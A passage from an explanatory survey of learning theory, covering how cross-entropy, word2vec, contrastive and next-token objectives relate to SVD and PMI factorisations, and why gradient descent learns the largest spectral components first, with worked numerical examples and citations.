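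## Do cross-entropy and next-token prediction lead to a decomposition too?

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the known results are approximate or hold only in a limit. The loss on a training example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. The model first gives each possible answer $a$ a score, or logit, which is the inner product $f(x)^\top g(a)$ of the input's feature vector and a weight vector for the answer, often plus a constant for each answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and the answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, so training on this loss is called next-token prediction.

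The squared-error proofs fail for cross-entropy because softmax puts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials into the loss, which doesn't expand as a square does. The Eckart–Young theorem therefore no longer gives the best features. Researchers have used three other approaches: assuming that the input gives little information about the answer, calculating the ideal scores and factorising them, and studying the direction in which the weights grow late in training. Each approach leads to the SVD of a different matrix.

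### When input and label are nearly independent

*On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* treats the case where inputs reveal only a little about the label. It works with the canonical dependence matrix, whose entries are

$$\tilde B(a,x)=\frac{P(x,a)-P(x)P(a)}{\sqrt{P(x)P(a)}}.$$

This is the expectation operator in matrix form, with the constant function removed, so its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the ones we already know, which were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the four-input example. Weak dependence means the sum of their squares is at most $\epsilon^2$ for some small $\epsilon$.

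Two approximations then turn cross-entropy into a squared error. When $r$ is small, $e^r$ is close to $1+r$, so the softmax probabilities are nearly linear in the logits. And the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, is close to half a weighted squared difference. The Eckart–Young theorem applies again, and the best $k$ features are the top $k$ singular functions. The excess loss that remains is

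$$\tfrac12\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2,$$

plus an error that shrinks faster than $\epsilon^2$. With no features at all, the formula gives half the sum of all the squares, which approximates the mutual information between input and label (the average PMI over real pairs).

The same analysis gives the best weights for any fixed set of features. Each label's weight vector is the difference between the average feature vector of the inputs with that label and the overall average, rescaled by the inverse of the features' covariance. Updating features and weights in turn then amounts to taking successive conditional averages, a standard way to compute an SVD. According to *On Universal Features*, gradient descent on a softmax classifier approximates this procedure.

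How weak does the dependence have to be? Suppose we move every probability in the four-input table nine-tenths of the way towards 0.25, so that the first row becomes 0.275, 0.255, 0.235, 0.235. The singular values shrink to 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. For a classifier whose only feature separates animals from vehicles, the formula predicts an excess loss of 0.0004, and the exact figure is 0.00038. In the original table the formula predicts 0.04, but the exact figure is 0.025. (The published theorem considers only features that give every input a different vector, which this one does not, but the formula for the total excess holds in the limit without that condition.)

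Ordinary classification is much further from the limit. With ten equally common classes and no label noise, there are nine non-constant singular values, all equal to 1. The formula gives a mutual information of 4.5, but the true value is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Next-token prediction varies by position, since almost any noun can follow "the" but little except "time" can follow "once upon a". The approximation is worst where the preceding text most strongly constrains the next token.

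One can also get a squared error by replacing the loss. In *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, Zhang (2025) bounds the next-token loss from above by a quadratic function, assuming bounded output vectors. After a rescaling that makes the features uncorrelated with equal variance, minimising the bound becomes an eigenvalue problem of the kind that canonical correlation analysis solves. But the features that minimise the bound need not minimise the loss itself. In *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space*, Xu and Zheng (2023) design training objectives for approximating the density ratio minus 1. Their theory, which assumes a network that can represent any feature, shows how to obtain the decomposition on purpose, but not whether a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy would find it.

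### Factorising the pointwise mutual information

When dependence is weak, the density ratio minus 1 is almost equal to the logarithm of the ratio, which is the PMI. When dependence is strong, the two differ, and the ideal score for several losses that contain logarithms is the PMI.

The classic case is word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. In its best-known version, the model learns to tell real pairs of a word $w$ and a neighbouring word $c$ from random pairs, with $k$ random pairs for each real one. It gives each pair a score $z$, the inner product of two vectors, and converts it into a probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the pair is real. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, found the ideal score by setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each pair separately:

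$$P(w,c)\,\sigma(-z)=k\,P(w)P(c)\,\sigma(z).$$

Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$, the solution is

$$z=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}-\log k,$$

the PMI shifted by a constant. The two sets of vectors together factorise the table of shifted PMI values.

This step requires every pair's score to be free to take its own value. In general that takes about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, whereas people normally use a few hundred. With fewer dimensions the model has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the loss doesn't weight them equally. Expanding it around the ideal scores shows that a small error on a pair with density ratio $r$ costs an amount proportional to $P(w)P(c)\,kr/(k+r)$. In the four-input table with $k=5$, an error on a matching pair, where $r=2$, therefore costs nearly four times as much as the same error on an unrelated pair, where $r=0.4$.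 The best low-dimensional solution is a weighted factorisation, which is generally not the truncated SVD of the PMI. (A quadratic approximation of the loss simplifies the problem enough to give word2vec's training dynamics in closed form.)

*Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for the contrastive loss behind most image–caption models. For a photograph $x$, minimizing this softmax loss raises the score of its own caption relative to those of other captions. The ideal score is the PMI times a constant called the temperature, plus any function of $x$ alone. One proposed explanation for why different models might come to resemble each other is that they all converge toward PMI.

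Li and colleagues define a PMI operator, which averages a function of the photograph, weighted by the PMI. They show that the best encoder with $D$ features has an excess loss of at most a constant times the sum of the operator's squared singular values after the first $D$. If the squared singular values fall off like $1/i^3$, for example, doubling the number of features cuts the bound to about a quarter.

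The proof shows that the encoder built from the truncated SVD has a low loss, but not that it has the lowest. Li and colleagues point out that the excess loss is a KL divergence, so the best encoder minimises that divergence rather than squared error. This can change which functions the encoder should represent. In the four-input example, the two leading terms of the PMI are the animal–vehicle function and the constant. But adding a constant to all of an input's scores leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, so a feature used for the constant is wasted. The encoder built from these two terms has an excess loss of about 0.025. An encoder that instead uses its second feature to separate cat from dog has an excess loss of about 0.013, even though the cat–dog function ranks below the constant in the SVD.

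Li and colleagues also give a model of the data in which a few features are enough for the exact PMI. Each pair belongs to one of $K$ hidden classes. Once we know the class, the photograph and the caption are independent, and the photograph reveals its class with certainty. If photograph $x$ belongs to class $k$, which has overall frequency $\pi_k$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(k\mid y)}{\pi_k}.$$

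The PMI operator then has rank at most $K$. Its singular functions on the photograph side span the class indicators (functions that are 1 on one class and 0 elsewhere), so the encoder is in effect a classifier. Those on the caption side span the logarithms of the class probabilities. In experiments on synthetic data of this kind, contrastive training recovered the predicted functions, and the effective number of dimensions matched the number of classes.

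Real captions don't fit this model well. If the class is "cat", the independence assumption implies that a caption mentioning a red sofa is no more likely for a photograph with a red sofa than for any other photograph of a cat. In the four-input example with animals and vehicles as the classes, the same assumption would make the rows for cat and dog identical. One could define much finer classes, but then $K$ would grow very large. Without hidden classes, the guarantee for neural networks is far weaker. If we assume only that the PMI changes at a bounded rate, and the simpler of the two inputs has 100 coordinates, then each halving of the target error multiplies the number of features that the theorem guarantees is enough by $2^{50}$, though fewer may be enough.

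Text doesn't meet a more basic requirement of the bound, which is that the PMI be continuous on a bounded, closed domain and therefore finite for every pair of context and token. In any collection of text, most tokens never follow most contexts, and the PMI of such a pair is minus infinity.

### What the weights grow towards late in training

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, start from these missing pairs. Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a model can approach the lowest possible loss only by lowering some logits indefinitely. This makes the weights grow without limit, so setting the derivative to zero, as Levy and Goldberg did, gives no finite solution. But the direction in which the weights grow can still converge, and Zhao and colleagues derive that direction.

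They list the $m$ distinct contexts in the training text (here, stretches of preceding tokens) and the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary. To simplify the problem, they assume that the network can give each context any vector and that the number of dimensions $d$ is at least $V$. They also use the solution with a very small penalty on squared weights in place of the result of very long training. This substitution is a heuristic, since researchers have only proved that the two agree for certain convex problems, and this problem isn't convex.

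Penalising the squared entries of two matrices is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which here is the table of logits $L$. As the penalty shrinks to zero, Zhao and colleagues prove that the table splits into two parts:

$$L\approx L^{\text{in}}+R\,L^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R\to\infty.$$

The finite part, $L^{\text{in}}$, sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow a context. The growing part separates these tokens from those that never do. Its direction, $L^{\text{mm}}$, is the table with the smallest sum of singular values among tables that meet two conditions: all tokens that follow a given context get the same value, and every other token gets a value at least 1 lower. So $L^{\text{mm}}$ depends only on which tokens ever follow which contexts, not on how often they do.

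This information makes up the support matrix $S$, which has a 1 wherever a token follows a context at least once and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the average of each column gives the centred support matrix $\tilde S$, which always meets the two conditions. Zhao and colleagues prove that $\tilde S$ equals $L^{\text{mm}}$ in certain symmetric cases, and they give a test based on its SVD that can confirm the equality in other cases. In general, they only conjecture that the two matrices have a similar geometry.

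Setting every 0.1 in the four-input table to zero and rescaling the rows leaves entries of 0.625 and 0.375. "Cat" and "dog" then share the same two possible next tokens, and "car" and "van" share the other two. Each column of $\tilde S$ has $\tfrac12$ for the tokens that occur and $-\tfrac12$ for the others. The SVD of $\tilde S$ has a single term, the animal–vehicle function, and the test confirms that $\tilde S=L^{\text{mm}}$. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" therefore converge in direction, even though the two contexts favour different tokens. The finite part keeps that difference as a gap of $\ln(0.625/0.375)\approx0.51$ between the logits of the two possible tokens, while the gap between possible and impossible tokens continues to grow. The original table has no zeros, so its centred support matrix is zero and nothing diverges.

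### Neural collapse

When each input has exactly one correct label, the same analysis gives a pattern that Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 and named neural collapse. They found that image classifiers trained long after they have fitted all their training images give nearly the same feature vector to every image in a class. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two of these averages is about 96 degrees (its cosine is $-1/9$).

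In Zhao and colleagues' setting, if each input has one label, each column of $S$ contains a single 1. If every label is also equally common, all the non-zero singular values of $\tilde S$ are equal, and factorising $\tilde S$ produces this arrangement. They prove a more general version for data in which every possible set of $k$ next tokens occurs for exactly one context, with neural collapse as the case $k=1$. The token vectors again have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each context vector points along the sum of the vectors of its possible next tokens.

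This result is stronger than the theorems about the leading subspace. For noise-free labels, those theorems fix only the span of the class indicators, so the angles between classes could be almost anything. The small penalty on the weights fixes the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between vectors, up to an overall scale, and leaves only a rotation free. The exact configuration therefore depends on the penalty, on balanced classes and on the assumption that the network can place each vector freely, as well as on the data. Because all the singular values are equal, neural collapse gives no evidence that features appear in order of importance.

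Natural text is much less symmetric. Different verbs tend to follow the same contexts, which makes some singular values of the support matrix larger than others and brings the vectors of similar words closer together.

### Tests on small transformers and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on small text datasets. Two of these datasets came from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories.

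| Training text | Tokens in vocabulary | Distinct contexts | Transformer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | 30 | 16 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions | $L^{\text{mm}}$ and $\tilde S$ |
| Selected TinyStories contexts | 104 | About 400 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions | $L^{\text{mm}}$ and $\tilde S$ |
| 100 full stories | 128 | About 100,000 | 12 layers, 256 dimensions | $\tilde S$ only |

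On the selected contexts, training brought the loss within about 0.0001 of its lowest possible value. Zhao and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of context vectors and every pair of token vectors, and compared these tables with the predicted ones, using a score designed for comparing images. In the two smaller experiments, the scores rose towards 1 during training, and the finite part of the logits approached its predicted value. The vectors for contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up close together, as did those for verbs like "go", "eat" and "sing".

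These results support the theory in the setting it assumes, since the transformers had more dimensions than tokens and were trained almost to the limit. They are weaker evidence that the models learn the support matrix rather than an alternative such as PMI, because contexts with the same possible next tokens usually have similar PMI values too. A high similarity score therefore doesn't by itself show that frequencies don't affect what the model learns.

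Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, examined whether the singular vectors of $\tilde S$ correspond to meanings. In a toy data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the first vector separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. For more natural text, they took 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens from TinyStories and another 10,000 from Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens in each case. Individual singular vectors had no clear meaning in this text. They instead grouped tokens by the signs of their entries in the first five to seven vectors, which allows for 32 to 128 groups. Some groups were easy to recognise, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and units of measurement.

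This clustering used the SVD of the data matrix itself, so it shows that the matrix contains linguistic structure, not that a network learned it. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, building and decomposing the support matrix would have taken too much computation, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis never compared its singular vectors with the model's. They instead applied the same grouping to the SVD of the model's token vectors and again found recognisable groups. They also argue that training learns the larger terms first, but they derive this for a squared loss.

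Large language models violate the main assumptions. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, far short of $d\ge V$. Leading models also don't reach the lowest possible loss on their training data, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. And the support matrix is more fragile than the frequencies, because a single misprint in a billion words can change an entry from 0 to 1 while barely affecting the corresponding probability.

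Long contexts are probably the hardest problem for this theory. In a large corpus, almost every passage of a few hundred tokens occurs only once, so it has one observed next token. If we treat each passage as a separate context, every column of the support matrix contains a single 1, as in neural collapse. No two tokens share a context, and the theory predicts that the similarity between token vectors depends only on how common the tokens are. "Go" and "eat" would be no closer than any two other words with the same frequencies. Zhao and Thrampoulidis avoid this by using short, frequent contexts, which have many possible next tokens. A real model is trained on long passages, so it can learn that "go" and "eat" are alike only if it represents different passages similarly. The theory leaves out the architecture's role in this because it assumes that a network can give each context any vector.

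## Why does gradient descent find the largest components first?

The theorems so far do not show whether a real training run, which starts from small random weights and stops after a finite number of steps, reaches the solutions they describe. In a few models simple enough to solve exactly, gradient descent learns the terms of an SVD roughly one at a time, largest first, so stopping early gives something close to a truncated SVD. This happens because each term grows at a rate proportional to its current strength times its singular value. Small differences between singular values therefore become large differences in strength.

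### A two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which predicts $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. This network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is nonlinear because the squared error depends on the product of two matrices that both change.

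Assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The data then affect training only through the input–output correlation matrix $\Sigma$. With small steps, the weights follow

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(\Sigma-W_2W_1),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=(\Sigma-W_2W_1)W_1^\top,$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The next step is to rewrite both matrices in the coordinates of the SVD of $\Sigma$. Each term of the SVD links one input direction to one output direction with singular value $s$, and physicists would call it a mode. Let $a$ be the strength with which the first layer passes the input direction to the hidden layer, and $b$ the strength with which the second layer passes it on to the output direction. If each mode has a hidden direction to itself, the modes don't interfere, and each obeys

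$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab).$$

So each layer learns at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. These equations keep $a^2-b^2$ constant, which means that layers that start out balanced, with $a=b$, stay balanced. The prediction depends only on the product $u=ab$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. The time it takes to get from $u_0$ to $u$ is

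$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}.$$

Starting from $u_0=0.001$, a mode with $s=3$ reaches half its final size after about $1.33\tau$, and a mode with $s=1$ after about $3.45\tau$. Because both curves are S-shaped, the larger mode nearly finishes growing before the smaller one has grown much. At $2\tau$ the larger mode is at 98% of its final size and the smaller one at 5%. If training stops there, the network's matrix is close to the first term of the SVD, which is the best rank-one approximation.

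The four-input example fits this setting if we show the network each one-hot input once per pass, with its row of the table as the target. The singular values are then 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. From the same start, the constant mode reaches half its final size at $3.5\tau$, the animal–vehicle mode at $5.3\tau$ and the two fine distinctions at $13.2\tau$. At $8\tau$ the network has learned that cats are animals but barely distinguishes them from dogs. Its predictions for "cat" are about 0.41, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.11, where the true row is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

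A network with a single layer behaves differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, make the comparison. With whitened inputs, each mode of a one-layer network obeys $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, so from a start at zero

$$b(t)=s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

Every mode reaches half its final size at $0.69\tau$, regardless of its singular value. Stopping early therefore gives a scaled-down copy of the whole matrix, not a truncated SVD. This means the sharp steps come from multiplying two sets of weights that both start small.

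Adding more layers makes the steps sharper. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that in a linear network with $N$ layers, the rate of change of a singular value $\sigma$ of the product matrix contains the factor $N\sigma^{2-2/N}$. For one layer this factor is 1. For a singular value of 0.01, $\sigma^{2-2/N}$ is 0.01 with two layers and about 0.002 with three, so small singular values stay small for longer.

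The equations also determine where training ends. If the data have more modes than the $d$ that fit in the hidden layer, every choice of $d$ modes is a stationary point, but Saxe and colleagues note that only the choice of the $d$ strongest is stable. So gradient descent on this network reaches the optimum in the Eckart–Young theorem. The hidden layer is still determined only up to a rotation, so a single hidden neuron generally mixes several modes. But the variance of the hidden vectors along each mode equals the mode's strength $u$, so when the singular values differ, ordinary PCA of the hidden layer separates the modes and orders them by strength.

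The derivation gave each mode its own hidden direction, but random weights don't. Saxe and colleagues tested whether this matters by training networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a tree with five levels. The modes competed for hidden units, which delayed them somewhat, but the curves stayed close to the formula. A network with a tanh nonlinearity followed similar curves, though the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task. Their 2018 paper connects the result to child development. With data on a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the network first separates animals from plants, then the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, and earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had shown the same order.

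### Stepwise learning without labels

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, found a similar equation for a simplified version of Barlow Twins. The features are linear, $f(x)=Wx$, and the training data are pairs of views $x$ and $x'$ of the same image. Let $\Gamma$ be the symmetrized matrix of average products between each coordinate of one view and each coordinate of the other. The cross-correlation between the features of the two views is $C=W\Gamma W^\top$, and the loss is the squared distance between $C$ and the identity matrix.

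Each eigenvector of $\Gamma$, with eigenvalue $\gamma$, contributes one eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $C$. When the weights line up with the eigenvectors, it obeys

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=8\gamma\,\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

This is the same S-curve, except that every mode ends at 1. The loss is the sum of $(1-\lambda)^2$ over the $d$ features, so it starts near $d$ and drops by about one each time the network learns a new direction. These steps occur even with only one layer of weights because the loss contains the product of $W$ with itself.

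Training order matters more for this loss than for the spectral contrastive loss, because any $d$ eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can bring the loss to zero if the weights have the right scale. In the four-input example, an encoder that represents the constant and the cat–dog distinction can reach zero loss, and so can one that represents the constant and the animal–vehicle distinction. Gradient descent from small weights finds the top eigenvectors because those directions grow fastest and fill the available features before the others become noticeable. Simon and colleagues also prove that among all solutions with zero loss, the ones made from the top eigenvectors have the smallest sum of squared weights.

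To connect this with neural networks, they use the fact that a very wide network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features, which its neural tangent kernel describes. Rewriting $\Gamma$ in terms of that kernel gives what they call a contrastive kernel, which combines the similarities built into the network with the pairing of views in the data. What gets decomposed therefore depends on the network as well as the density ratio. If the two views are identical, the pairing adds nothing, and the network learns the top eigenfunctions of its own tangent kernel.

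Simon and colleagues tested the theory in settings that were progressively less like the one it describes. With a linear model and 500 pairs of crops from small photographs, the measured steps matched the predicted times and sizes. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, using the Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg losses. With small starting weights, the number of large eigenvalues in the embeddings rose one step at a time for all three losses. With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues still split into a band that had grown and a band that had not, but for Barlow Twins and VICReg they seemed to move from one band to the other a few at a time. The hidden layers, which people use for later tasks, showed steps at the same times as the output. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

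Steps in the eigenvalues show that the representation gains dimensions gradually, but not which functions those dimensions represent. To test this, Simon and colleagues compared the span of 50 learned features with the span that their formula predicts. The formula predicted the embeddings poorly when they used the tangent kernel of the untrained network. When they used the kernel measured after training, the prediction captured a little over 50% of the learned span, well above chance. Even this partial match somewhat overstates how well the formula predicts learning, because the trained kernel already contains what the network learned from the data.

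### A word2vec-like model in closed form

Levy and Goldberg's result about word2vec left open which low-rank approximation of the PMI the method finds. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) suggested an answer by expanding the word2vec objective near zero, which gives a spectral method, one that computes eigenvectors. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved for the whole course of training in a close relative of word2vec.

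They made three changes. They used one vector $w_i$ per word instead of word2vec's two. They replaced the loss with its Taylor approximation around zero, up to the square of the inner products $w_i^\top w_j$. And they weighted word pairs so that errors on all pairs count equally, which roughly imitates word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. With these changes, completing the square turns the loss into

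$$\frac{g}{4}\left\|WW^\top-M^\star\right\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors and $g$ is a constant. With equal weights on real and random pairs, the target matrix is

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. The numerator measures how far the two words are from occurring independently, and the denominator makes that deviation relative.

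In terms of the density ratio $r$, the entry is $2(r-1)/(r+1)$, which is close to the PMI for moderate ratios. In the four-input table, matching pairs ($r=2$) have an entry of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69, and unrelated pairs ($r=0.4$) have an entry of $-0.86$ and a PMI of $-0.92$. The two differ more for pairs that rarely or never occur together, because the PMI falls toward minus infinity as $r$ approaches zero, while the entries of $M^\star$ never go below $-2$.

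By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best $d$-dimensional word vectors come from the top $d$ eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, up to a rotation. This requires the top $d$ eigenvalues not to be negative, which Karkada and colleagues say is easily satisfied in practice. Training from very small random weights reaches these vectors along the now familiar S-curves. The variance of the word vectors along the $k$th direction rises from its starting value $s_k^2(0)$ to $\lambda_k$ around the time

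$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2(0)}.$$

If we treat the inputs and contexts of the four-input table as the same four words, $M^\star$ has eigenvalues of about 2.56 for the animal–vehicle function, 0.48 for each of the two finer functions, and $-0.87$ for the constant. Starting from 0.001, the model learns the animal–vehicle function at time 3.1 and the finer ones at about 12.7. It never learns the constant, which the truncated SVD of the PMI includes, because $WW^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues.

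Karkada and colleagues compared five sets of 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words, all based on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested each set on analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which are completed by adding and subtracting vectors. Two other tests, MEN and WordSim353, compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings.

| Method | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
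|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorising $M^\star$ directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorising PMI with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorising PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The analogy scores distinguish the candidate matrices. The similarity ratings rule out the plain PMI but don't distinguish $M^\star$ from the PMI without its negative values. Comparing the learned directions is more direct, and word2vec's directions also resembled the simplified model's more than those of either version of the PMI. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the first three principal components corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. By the hundredth component, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme.

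This is probably the clearest case of a network whose features we can compute without training it. Building and factorising $M^\star$ took about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The PMI doesn't work for this because rare pairs with huge negative values dominate the least-squares fit. Karkada and colleagues argue that gradient descent never gets near those values in finite time because the loss is almost flat in their direction.

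The order of the components also affects how well the vectors represent analogies. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) study an artificial language in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. When the attributes have weak effects of similar strength, the leading eigenvectors of the density ratio, after the constant one, are the single attributes, and products of two or more attributes come later. Vectors built from the single attributes complete analogies almost perfectly, because changing "masculine" to "feminine" shifts every word's vector by the same amount. Including the products makes that shift vary from word to word. Karkada and colleagues similarly find on Wikipedia that the direction shared by pairs such as "went" and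 "going" lies mostly in a few leading components, and that later components largely add noise to it. Analogy scores can still rise as components are added, because the extra dimensions also move the competing answers further away.

### When the conditions fail

Small starting weights give the strong modes time to grow before the weak ones do. If both modes of the two-layer network start at 0.5, the one with $s=1$ is already at half its final size, and no sequence is visible. The separation improves only slowly as the starting weights shrink. From 0.001, the mode with $s=1$ is at 5% of its final size when the mode with $s=3$ reaches 98%. From one millionth, it is at 0.05%, and both modes take roughly twice as long to learn. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) shows that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, stopping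 at a suitable time between two steps in this sequence gives exactly the truncated decomposition. With sufficiently large starting weights, training can instead enter the lazy regime, where the features barely change.

Ordinary starting weights are not vanishingly small, so it matters how well the theory holds for larger ones. There is fairly good evidence that it holds for word2vec. Karkada and colleagues trained with its standard initialization, small batches and an ordinary learning rate, and the singular values still grew in agreement with the formula. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that the low-rank behaviour depends much less on the scale of the starting weights when a network has three or more layers. For random starting weights, however, both the word2vec-like result and the one for Barlow Twins rest on informal derivations, though their authors expect that rigorous proofs are possible.

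The sequence may also be temporary. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a linear network that sees red and blue squares and circles. They measure how similar the direction from circle to square is for red and blue items, using the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A shape mode pushes the cosine towards 1, and a mode for particular combinations of shape and colour lowers it. If the shape mode has four times the growth factor of the combination mode, their formula gives a final cosine of 1/3 from any starting scale. Before that, the cosine peaks at about 0.90 if both modes start at 0.01 (in units set by the penalty on the output weights), and above 0.999 if they start at one millionth. Stopping near the peak therefore gives an almost pure shape feature, which further training mixes with the combination mode.

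The same paper shows that, without whitening, the growth factor of a mode is the product of two eigenvalues, one measuring its strength in the inputs and the other its strength in the targets. The network can therefore learn a distinction late if it is faint in the inputs, even if the targets depend on it heavily, and changing the units of an input coordinate can change the order. When the inputs and targets don't share a set of directions, the modes don't separate and the solution above doesn't apply. One-hot inputs are a milder case because they are uncorrelated in the required sense, but natural text uses some words far more often than others, which is one reason Karkada and colleagues needed to reweight the pairs. Without a suitable weighting, they don't know which low-rank solution training finds. Weighting can also remove the order, as when Zhao and Thrampoulidis chose weights for a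 squared loss that made all the singular factors of their next-token model grow at the same time.

In nonlinear networks, it isn't clear in advance which matrix to decompose. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind in practice, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any one example, the network is therefore linear, with some neurons switched off. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to match a ReLU network with a linear network whose pathways open and close depending on the example. Each pathway learns only from the examples that open it, so it has its own correlation matrix and its own SVD.

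They tested this on four data points whose first two coordinates form an exclusive-or pattern, which no linear rule can classify. A third coordinate separates the classes by a gap of $2\Delta$. The task can be solved with two pathways, which exploit the gap, or with four, one for each point. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons followed whichever solution was faster to learn. It switched at $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, below which it used the more complicated rule even though a linear one would have worked. "Largest first" therefore still holds as a race between pathways, but the winner need not be the simplest function of the input. The exact solution also assumes that we know which neurons are active for which examples, and that the weights align with the singular vectors.

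The nonlinearity also matters. Yang and colleagues find that networks with the error function, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, behave much as the linear theory predicts. In ReLU networks, the outcome depends more on the geometry of the inputs and less on that of the targets.

Adaptive optimizers are the least understood case. Adam, which trains most language models, divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Strong modes get their head start from larger gradients, and this division removes much of the difference. In an extreme version, each weight belongs to a single mode, and every weight moves at the same constant speed in whichever direction lowers the loss. Both $a$ and $b$ then grow in proportion to time, and a mode is complete when $a$ reaches $\sqrt{s}$. The mode with $s=1$ therefore finishes before the mode with $s=3$, which reverses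 the usual order. In a real network each weight contributes to many modes, so Adam need not reverse the order, but none of the solutions above covers Adam. Simon and colleagues suggest that an optimizer could speed up self-supervised training by deliberately concentrating on directions with eigenvalues near zero, since much of the training time passes before weak modes appear.

### Low rank or small norm?

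When the data determine the whole target matrix, a linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns all of its terms, and the preference for large terms affects only the order in which it learns them. The preference affects the final result when many matrices fit the data equally well. Researchers study this with matrix completion, in which the network is trained on some entries of a matrix, such as users' ratings of films, and has to predict the rest. A product of two full-size matrices can fit the known entries with any values elsewhere, but gradient descent from small weights tends to find low-rank solutions, which often recover the missing entries.

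As an explanation, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent starting from very small weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for a special case, and Arora and colleagues extended the proof to networks of any depth. But in Arora and colleagues' experiments on 100-by-100 matrices, the conjecture held only when the network was trained on many of the entries, in which case the minimum-norm and minimum-rank solutions coincide. With fewer entries, gradient descent found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a smoothed count of the significant singular values, than the minimum-norm solution. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

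Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found an example with a single missing entry $w$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

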